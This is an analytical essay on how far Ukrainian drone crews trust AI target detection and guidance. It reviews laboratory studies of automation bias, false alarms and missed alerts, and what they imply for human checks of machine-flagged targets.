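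Pilots can learn when guidance fails more easily than when recognition fails. After a lock, the drone hits or misses within a minute or so, and another drone can often film the result. A pilot who flies every day could learn fairly well when locks fail. With recognition, pilots often don't find out whether the tool was right. If a pilot dismisses a box around a real truck under a net, probably nobody will go back and find the mistake. If a crew destroys a convincing decoy, the footage may look like a success. Pilots who have learned to trust good guidance could then trust recognition too, particularly when one screen shows both. This is an inference from how the tools work, and no published study of Ukrainian crews has tested it.

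It is hardest to judge how far to trust a detection when the pilot notices the target only because the software marked it. If the pilot spots a truck before the software boxes it, the two detections are largely independent, so each helps confirm the other. The pilot's agreement is a weaker check when the software first boxes a grey smudge and the pilot then decides it looks a bit like a truck, because the box drew the pilot's eye to the smudge and suggested what it was.

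Suppose the software marks 100 objects, of which 50 are vehicles and 50 are not. A pilot with a clear picture confirms 45 of the vehicles and 5 of the false targets, so 90% of the confirmed targets are real. A second pilot, who sees only smudges and boxes, also confirms 45 of the vehicles but accepts 35 of the false targets, so only 56% of the confirmed targets are real. The second pilot's review has added very little, because 50% of the software's marks were already correct. In both cases, a log would show that a human confirmed every target.

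A mark on something the pilot can't see may still be a good reason to fly closer. As the drone approaches, the object grows in the picture and the pilot may be able to judge it independently, provided the link holds and the pilot hasn't already locked on and stopped looking. But CEPA's article says that AI markers speed up crews' decisions especially when the link is degraded, which is also when crews are least able to check the marks.

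### Have operators changed their minds?

Michael was doubtful around the start of 2025, Mex was grateful in November 2025, and Radio Svoboda's speaker was delighted in October 2026. They are three different people talking about different products, so this sequence isn't good evidence that trust grew.

The tools changed a great deal over this period. In November 2024, only a small proportion of Ukraine's drones used AI guidance, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. The government had just ordered its first 3,000 drones with machine vision. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained "build-your-own" kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but if he's right, a pilot who tried one of those kits had good reason to distrust it.

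In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. That September, *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that the drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. By November, manufacturers had put some of the AI systems into thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Around then, Bild concluded from the Azov videos that automatic target detection was gradually becoming routine, benborges.xyz reports. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and wants the technology on every front-line drone.

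Michael and Mex were therefore probably judging tools of different quality, and the rise in praise for terminal guidance could simply reflect better guidance. Doubts about the other tools continued into 2026, when both Brovdi and the officer who complained about missed targets were speaking. In September of that year, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) still reported that AI could not fully replace the operator. Showing a change of attitude would require interviewing the same pilots again, and nobody appears to have published such interviews.

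### How far to believe the interviews

Military press officers usually influence whom a reporter meets and where. For Kakissis's report of October 2026, a photographer photographed an operator with the call sign "Professor" flying a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law at a test site. A reporter can see how the equipment works there, but no Russian unit is jamming the link or putting out decoys. Even an honest pilot may therefore say little about how the software performs in the worst conditions.

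Developers have products to sell, so they have reason to promote autonomy. In The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*, The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Aznyuk, looks forward to drones that find a target, bomb it and return by themselves, so that a soldier need only press a button in an app. Another developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, says in Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that completely autonomous drones went through key tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. But after more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts, Euromaidan Press concluded in 2026 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. This may conflict less with Kokhanovskyi's claim than it seems to, because a few successful tests would not make a weapon that units can rely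 on.

Oleksii Babenko, who heads the manufacturer Vyriy Drone, said that machine vision wasn't developing as fast as the company had expected, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of the Forbes report. His admission is more convincing because it could hurt the company's sales. The anonymous officer's criticism also deserves some extra weight, because he was faulting his own side's models. But outsiders can't find out which systems he tested or how many times.

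Even a candid interview may not show how an operator acts in flight. Mex used the guidance because he could not have hit the tank without it, and he might have used a system he trusted much less. A pilot may also avoid a tool for reasons unrelated to trust. Volkov's unit likes its AI drones, but according to CEPA's article, simpler fibre-optic drones, which pilots control through a cable that Russia can't jam, still dominate the battlefield.

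Evidence about behaviour is scarcer and mixed. The experienced pilots in Andreasen's account, who often fly the last stretch by hand, seem to trust their own skill more than the lock. The Azov videos show pilots accepting automatic boxes, but a unit that publishes its strikes has little reason to include the boxes its pilots rejected. Volkov's remark about double-checking locks shows what a commander expects of operators, but measuring how often they do it would require counting the locks they examined and the ones they cancelled.

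## How readily do people follow wrong machine advice, and are soldiers different?

Nobody has published a count of the false detection boxes and bad target locks that Ukrainian crews accept. Psychologists can count such errors in a laboratory because they plant the wrong advice themselves and know when someone follows it. They have done so since the 1990s, first with simulated cockpits and more recently with pictures of aircraft and imaginary drone targets. Most of their participants were students or members of the public, with a few groups of pilots, radiologists and cadets.

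### When the aid does the looking

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, alone at a computer. They focused mostly on using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

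Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always correct, so they could check it by looking at another part of the same screen. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

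The students who used the aid followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. This suggests that a drone pilot who tells a reporter that the software makes mistakes may still accept its mistakes.

Mosier and Skitka think people make these errors because they use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence themselves. A student busy with the joystick concentrates on it because the aid seems to be monitoring the gauges. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

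Skitka also considered whether people look at the gauges but believe the computer instead. In a test of this explanation, 70 students read about an airliner in trouble. The computer reported that one engine was on fire, the gauges indicated that the other was failing, and the students had to choose which to shut down. They made this choice 18 times, with different figures for how reliable each source was. Overall they showed no preference for the computer and generally went with the more reliable source. So people seem to weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when they are shown it, and the errors in the simulator probably came from not looking. This support is indirect, because the students didn't have to fly an aircraft while they decided.

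If that is right, a duty officer is more likely to catch an error visible in the flagged frame than one that only another map layer or a second drone would reveal.

Two more scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear plant, gave a different result. When one source called for action and the other for doing nothing, students leaned towards action, especially if inaction could be dangerous. It made little difference whether the computer or the gauges called for it. But when acting was also risky in the car scenario, because the driver would have to pull over in an unsafe neighbourhood, students went with the more reliable source instead. Detection alerts only call for action, because the system doesn't send an alert when a tree line is empty. An officer who fears missing a Russian gun may lean towards accepting alerts, while one who also fears hitting a Ukrainian crew may weigh the evidence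 more carefully.

In another experiment, Skitka found no significant difference in either kind of error between 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The second student in each pair was supposed to help watch the instruments but also had multiplication problems to do. People in a Ukrainian command post have their own work too, so their presence near a screen is weak evidence that anyone would notice a false alert.

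Even so, the aid improved the students' performance overall. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. The net benefit could easily be larger for a duty officer with thirty drone feeds, because nobody can watch that many as accurately as the unaided students did their task.

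### Why a dependable aid catches people out

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias even in people who, unlike the busy students, had a single task. Many researchers had assumed that it occurs only when people have several competing tasks. The single tasks were typically diagnoses in which people found it hard to verify the machine's answer. Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to the mental effort a decision takes. By that reasoning, an analyst watching only one feed could still accept a false alert if the object is a few grey pixels under a net. They also warned that the studies measured automation bias inconsistently and that few reported a proper comparison with unaided people.

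*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also quotes the review's finding that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People probably stop checking a consistently accurate aid because they almost never find errors, while periods of poor accuracy give them a reason to keep checking.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy itself makes automation bias more likely, but a comparison of steady with varying accuracy doesn't fully support that. Even if they are right, a worse model wouldn't necessarily be safer. Suppose one model is wrong in 1 alert out of 100, and an officer accepts 80% of its wrong alerts. Another is wrong in 20 out of 100, which makes the officer more wary, so the officer accepts only 50% of its wrong alerts. Despite this extra caution, the officer would accept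 an average of 10 false targets per 100 alerts from the second model, compared with 0.8 from the first.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

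These radiologists are the closest match in the published experiments to Ukraine's video analysts, since both examine images for a living. Experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones, but even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated. But a Ukrainian unit could go through the same sequence if a new model detected vehicles well in bare winter fields and the crew still trusted it in summer, when leaves cover the tree lines.

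### A marked target can hide an unmarked one

Software that marks a target directs people's attention to it, which psychologists call cueing. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets in terrain while working out how the terrain matched a map. They varied whether cues pointed to the targets, how reliable the cues were and how realistic the scene looked.

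Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Wickens, reports that cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene. This is the main result of this line of work. The strength of the effect depended on how reliable the cues were.

The students in Skitka's simulator missed events because the aid didn't alert them. A correct cue can also make people miss something the software hasn't marked. An analyst may zoom in on a truck in a green box, confirm that it is Russian, and fail to notice the people standing behind it. Avengers mainly detects equipment, so it is especially likely to leave people on foot unmarked. If they are civilians or soldiers trying to surrender, the strike could be wrong even though the alert was correct.

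### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested machine advice on military target identification with a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features partly or completely hidden.

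Participants first gave their own answer. They then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was no better than a coin toss under either description.

People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and how much they had used it. In the researchers' model, people with the least background changed 20% of their answers, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, while people who know more understand its limits. Some of the changes corrected mistakes, so these rates measure overall reliance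 on AI, not how often people relied on it wrongly.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice picture right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25% among those who got none right. But most participants did little better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on the practice pictures, with no time limit, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

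In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 analysed trials (3.9%), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The two groups rejected correct advice almost equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of the trials and the civilians in 45.1%.

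All four percentages are shares of all analysed trials. The advice was correct in many of those trials, so 3.9% and 9.0% are lower than the rates at which wrong advice misled participants. Kahn and colleagues also modelled the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, where the picture showed enough for a participant to find the right answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, they predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

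Even these figures probably include trials in which the advice could do no harm. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the matched civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were similarly accurate, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the civilians'. These rough estimates suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published percentages imply.

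The figures for rejecting correct advice are less trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Random advice should have contradicted the first answer in only half of them, or about 262. The actual total is 516, nearly twice that, and the civilian total is too high by a similar factor. The analysis may therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Some people counted as rejecting correct advice could then have kept a first answer that was already correct.

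Kahn and colleagues caution that people who kept their answer may have done so more because they were confident in it than because they distrusted the AI. Their data are therefore much better evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice than that cadets were as averse to algorithms as civilians.

### Random advice before a simulated strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people followed machine advice far more often. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilian allies. Participants then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

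After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion, disagreeing at random half the time. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike.

The researchers ran the experiment with 135 students and again online with 423 adults. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online group 67.3%. When it agreed, both groups almost always kept their answer. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy dropped to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the online group it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

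The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when advised by a humanoid with a face and gestures, and 65.1% when advised by a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. An alert on a command-post screen also lacks a face, so it could be almost as persuasive as the humanoid.

Participants changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants were also less likely to change an "ally" answer than an "enemy" one. If crews behave the same way, pilots will be less likely to follow AI advice to strike a soldier they had judged Ukrainian than advice to spare one they had judged Russian.

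How foolish these reversals were is debatable. The symbol was no longer in the picture on the screen, so participants could check only their memory. They also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. The online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and deferring to it would have made sense if that had been true. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

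A simpler test in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* also gave people little other information. Participants saw the results of a scan of several people and had to say which one was a terrorist. Nobody in the unaided group chose person C, but 35% of those told that an AI had picked C chose C too. They said they trusted the AI and believed it didn't make mistakes.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | How often they followed it |
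|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students with an aid | Yes, on gauges that were always right | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | Yes, against the aircraft's visible features | 8.3% of wrong AI advice, easier rounds |
| Kahn and colleagues | Matched civilians | Yes, against the aircraft's visible features | 18.2% of wrong AI advice, easier rounds |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students | No, only from memory | 58.3% of random disagreements |
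| Holbrook and colleagues | Online adults | No, only from memory | 67.3% of random disagreements |

The rates differ so much partly because the experiments measured different things and put people in different situations. Kahn and colleagues' participants had studied the picture and given an answer before they received the AI's advice. Holbrook's had also answered first, but they doubted their memory and couldn't look again. Skitka's students could have checked every instruction, but they were busy flying and had formed no opinion before the aid gave its advice. A low rate of following wrong advice may therefore require both usable evidence and a reason to look at it.

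### Are soldiers different?

The cadets did better than the civilians, but the comparison can't show that military training was the reason. All the cadets were at one American academy in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians. The cadets also knew more about AI. They had volunteered from a group of 529, and the volunteers may have been more careful than their classmates.

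The gap remained after the model controlled for some of these differences, including knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which is evidence against AI education as the explanation. The model did not control for country or year. Kahn and colleagues argue that the year doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But people's willingness to follow an AI's advice may have changed a lot between 2022 and 2025, as millions began using chatbots. A group of American civilians tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison.

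One result does suggest that the cadets used advice more intelligently than the civilians. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI or a human. If drone crews are similar, a wrong AI detection could be as persuasive on the Delta map under a colleague's name as it was in the software's coloured box.

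Professionals have also followed false alerts. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, they wrote that such a warning was not enough by itself and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire.

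Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots described their decisions after simulated flights, they tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A Ukrainian drone pilot who sincerely recalls checking a target before a strike may be mistaken in the same way. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

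This makes it hard to interpret *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions. Participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral understanding, and none wrote of following it blindly. They may have been sincere, but the pilots were presumably sincere in what they wrote too. People may also be warier of a machine that makes moral arguments than of one that reports a truck's location.

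In real operations, military crews have both trusted wrong machine output and rejected correct output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving the American Patriot air-defence system, in which three people died. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the organisation routinely relied on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The two cases cannot show how often either error occurs, but both involved trained crews, so training does not always prevent these errors.

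### What carries over to Ukraine

The cadets' 8.3% would be a poor estimate for a Ukrainian duty officer. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an officer often looks at a feed only because an alert has flashed. In this respect the officer is more like Skitka's students, who were doing something else when a prompt arrived. The cadets are a better match for an FPV pilot who has a clear picture and forms an opinion before any detection box appears.

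The cadets were also safe and rested, and worked from still pictures. Ukrainian crews may be tired and under fire, which could make them check less. Moving video could make errors easier or harder to catch. A crew can circle a suspicious shape until the glint disappears, but a pilot diving at a target through a broken signal may see less than a cadet with one clear photograph. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per picture, which is tight but may be more than a pilot gets.

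Training differs too. West Point cadets spend years preparing to become officers and take courses on working with AI, while Ukrainian soldiers can learn some drone autonomy features in less than a day.

Many Ukrainian crews, however, have far more relevant experience than anyone in these experiments. A pilot who has watched hundreds of hours of thermal video knows what a Russian truck looks like, while most of Horowitz and Kahn's participants could barely tell the two kinds of aircraft apart. The mammogram study suggests that such skill reduces automation bias considerably but does not eliminate it. It should help most with familiar errors, such as metallic puddles, and least with a type of decoy the crew has never seen.

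Crews also get feedback, whereas Holbrook's participants could not find out that the robot was guessing. A unit whose software was wrong half the time would notice after a few wasted drones and probably switch it off. The reversal rates of 58% and 67% are therefore unlikely to apply to everyday use of an established system. They may be closer to what happens when crews get little feedback, for instance because the model is new or because destroying a convincing decoy looks like a success.

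How often the advice is wrong also matters. It was wrong half the time in the aircraft experiments, 30% of the time in the second part of the mammogram study, and only about 6% of the time in Skitka's simulator. The ministry hasn't published the share of Avengers alerts that are correct, so the system's error rate can't be compared with these.

There is even less evidence on omission errors. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure them, because participants in the rounds without advice gave one answer and moved on. The best figures still come from the 80 students in Skitka's simulator, who missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, compared with 3% of those events without an aid. These figures don't apply directly to an officer watching thirty feeds, who would miss far more than 3% of the vehicles without software. But an officer who expects an alert for every vehicle may spot fewer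 of the 30% that Avengers misses than a colleague without software would, even if the alerts help the officer find more vehicles in total.

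## What do false alarms and missed targets do to the people watching?

An officer who works with alerts every day develops a sense of how often they are wrong and trusts the next one more or less as a result. But the share of correct alerts depends on the sector as well as the software, so two officers using the same detection model could reach opposite conclusions about how reliable it is.

### One detector, two sectors

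Three numbers determine the positive predictive value (PPV) of an alert: the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the share of scenes that hold a target, *b*. Out of all the scenes it examines, the software correctly flags a share *b* × *d* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives:

PPV = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In an invented example, a detector finds 70% of vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of empty clips. In a quiet sector, 10 clips in 1,000 show a vehicle. The detector flags 7 of them along with about 50 empty clips, so about 12% of its alerts are right. In a busy sector, 100 clips in 1,000 show a vehicle. The detector flags 70 of them along with 45 empty clips, so about 61% of its alerts are right.

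| Per 1,000 clips | Quiet sector | Busy sector |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a vehicle | 10 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 7 | 70 |
| False alerts | about 50 | 45 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 61% |
| Vehicles missed | 3 | 30 |
| Share of unflagged clips that hide a vehicle | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Share of all clips judged correctly | 94.8% | 92.5% |

The detector works equally well in both sectors. It flags 70% of clips with a vehicle and 5% of clips without one, so an alert multiplies the odds of a vehicle by 14. In the quiet sector, that turns odds of 1 to 99 into 14 to 99, and the clip is still probably empty. In the busy sector, it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 14 to 9, so the clip probably shows a vehicle.

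If checking is quick, the software is useful even on the quiet sector, though the officer there may decide it isn't. At ten seconds a clip, the officer would need nearly three hours to look through all 1,000 clips, but under ten minutes to check the 57 flagged ones, which include 7 of the 10 vehicles.

The lack of an alert, by contrast, is less reliable on the busy sector, where an unflagged clip is about ten times as likely to contain a vehicle as on the quiet one. An officer who moves from the quiet sector to the busy one should therefore trust alerts more and the lack of them less, which is hard for anyone who thinks of the software as simply good or bad.

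Outsiders can't do this calculation for Avengers without its false-alarm rate, which may change with the weather. *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*, a defence ministry article published by Digital State UA, says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light, but false alarms could well be more common in those conditions.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system: compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when none does. A duty officer who opens every flagged feed at once is highly compliant, and one who never looks at an unflagged feed is highly reliant. Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors.

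In principle, people's compliance with alerts should depend only on how often the alerts are correct, so false alarms should reduce it. Their reliance on the system when it gives no alert should depend only on how often there is in fact no target, so misses should reduce it.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this with 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots flew to targets and used a camera to answer questions about them, such as what weapons stood beside a building. Along the way, they also searched for small camouflaged targets and watched the drone's gauges for faults. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert for faults. One aid was perfect. Over ten faults, another made three false alarms and one miss, and the third made one false alarm and three misses. Pilots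 with the imperfect aids knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught while busy with the camera | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

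Every group caught every fault when the pilots weren't busy. But while examining a target, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid caught fewer than half, far worse than pilots with no aid. Eye tracking helped explain the misses by showing that these pilots took 16 seconds after an alert to look at the gauges, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two aided groups. Once they looked, they also seem to have spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group checking that the fault was real.

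Pilots whose aid tended to miss faults reacted to its alerts immediately, but they watched the gauges more when it was silent, which left less attention for the ground. They found the fewest camouflaged targets, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and each group had only about ten pilots.

A duty officer with three headsets is more like the busy pilots than the idle ones. But the alerts in this experiment concerned gauges, which pilots tend to rank below their other tasks. An officer may be less willing to leave an alert waiting if it could point to a Russian howitzer.

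In the experiment, the seven extra seconds were a drawback because the fault went unattended for longer. In a Ukrainian command post, the same delay might give an analyst time to see that a supposed vehicle is a puddle. False alarms can therefore delay a justified strike, but they can also help prevent a mistaken one if the person eventually checks the alert.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

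Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley suspected that false alarms did more than reduce compliance. In their experiment for *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 test trials contained a fault. One aid sounded an alert for all 40 faults but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. Another never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

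The false-alarm-prone aid slowed students down. They accepted 93% of its correct alerts but took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with a perfect aid and 0.91 with no aid. They also made commission errors, accepting 35% of its false alerts even though they knew about its weakness and had the gauge in front of them.

Their joystick performance also suffered while the aid was silent. This aid never missed a fault, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, but they apparently kept watching it. Misses had fewer side effects, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts as fast as those with the perfect one.

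Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may reduce people's trust in the whole system because they are annoying and easy to notice, while misses can go unseen. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this explanation in their 2012 paper, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". They learned after every image whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible. When 95% of red cues were correct, students used the green cues. When only 75% of red cues were correct, they ignored the green ones, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

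These students also trusted the cues too little. They would have done better by following every cue without looking at the picture. Even a careful human check can make results worse if the person is worse than the machine at spotting targets, which may sometimes be true of an analyst looking at a few grey pixels.

The newest experiment favours Meyer's original distinction. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. People complied more with alerts from the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the false-alarm-prone one. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, so people can apparently lose equal trust in two systems and still change their behaviour in opposite ways. Asking a Ukrainian officer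 how far he trusts Avengers therefore wouldn't reveal whether he ignores its alerts or keeps scanning the silent feeds.

Other results suggest that false alarms are not always worse than misses. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation by Schuler (2024), describes work by Gérard and Manzey in which operators followed alarms blindly about 25% less when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their blind trust in silence fell by the same amount when the accuracy of silence dropped only from 98% to 93%. In two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots watching for air traffic conflicts did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often.

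It often makes sense to set an artillery detector to accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer guns, because an analyst can dismiss a false alert in seconds, while a missed gun may keep firing. This works only as long as the analyst keeps looking at the alerts.

Crews also learn much less about misses than participants in these experiments did. The student pilots saw a red screen and heard an alarm when they failed to notice a fault. An officer whose software misses a tank under a net may never find out, but a false alarm is obvious once somebody checks it and finds a puddle. Ukrainian crews could therefore become too suspicious of alerts and too ready to assume an area is clear when the software flags nothing, though no study has tested this.

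### When an aid is worse than none

Imperfect software usually helps people unless it is wrong too often. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable it needs to be. As Schuler recounts, they found that people generally did better with an aid than without one if it was more than about 70% reliable, and worse if it was less reliable than that. The estimate is rough because reliability explained only 41% of the variation in performance.

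Detection software can lead a crew to miss more targets even if it finds more than a person would alone. Suppose an officer would spot 60 of 100 vehicles unaided, and software correctly flags 70. If the officer is so tired of false alerts that he dismisses 20 of the correct ones without looking, and he no longer scans feeds without alerts, he and the software together find only 50.

The 70% threshold and the ministry's 70% for Avengers measure different things. Reliability in these studies is the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including when it gives no alert. The ministry's figure is a detection rate, which covers only scenes with a target. The two imperfect aids that Dixon and colleagues tested were both 60% reliable, but one detected every fault and the other only 20% of them.

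In the two-sector example, a detector with a 70% detection rate classifies about 95% of clips correctly on the quiet sector, because most clips there are empty and it correctly raises no alert on most of those. Software that never raised an alert would score 99% there. Reliability is therefore a poor guide when targets are rare. Schuler notes that laboratory experiments generally include more hazards than real life does, so even a published reliability figure for Avengers would be hard to compare with the 2007 threshold.

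Wickens and Colcombe warn in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even if they would do better without it. In Meyer's 2001 paper, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students adjusted partly to how accurate a warning was, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. The worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging.

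Vezha flashes an alert beside the feed, while other Ukrainian systems draw a box on the picture itself. If Meyer's finding carries over to these displays, a pilot will find it harder to disregard a wrong box than an analyst will to disregard a false flashing alert. A correct box is also more useful than a correct flashing alert, because it shows where to look.

### Crying wolf

After enough false alarms, people may start ignoring alerts altogether. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, and it depends heavily on whether people can check the alerts. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct, depending on the system. When participants could not check the alarms, they ignored many from the less accurate systems. When they could look at further evidence, they ignored far fewer, even when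 checking took more effort. But participants began ignoring alarms again when the researchers made their other task more demanding.

Analysts using Vezha are better placed to check alerts because the video is right beside the alert, so a high false-alarm rate may at first make them check more. They are most likely to start dismissing alerts without looking at the video when radio traffic picks up, which in many sectors will be when Russian vehicles are moving.

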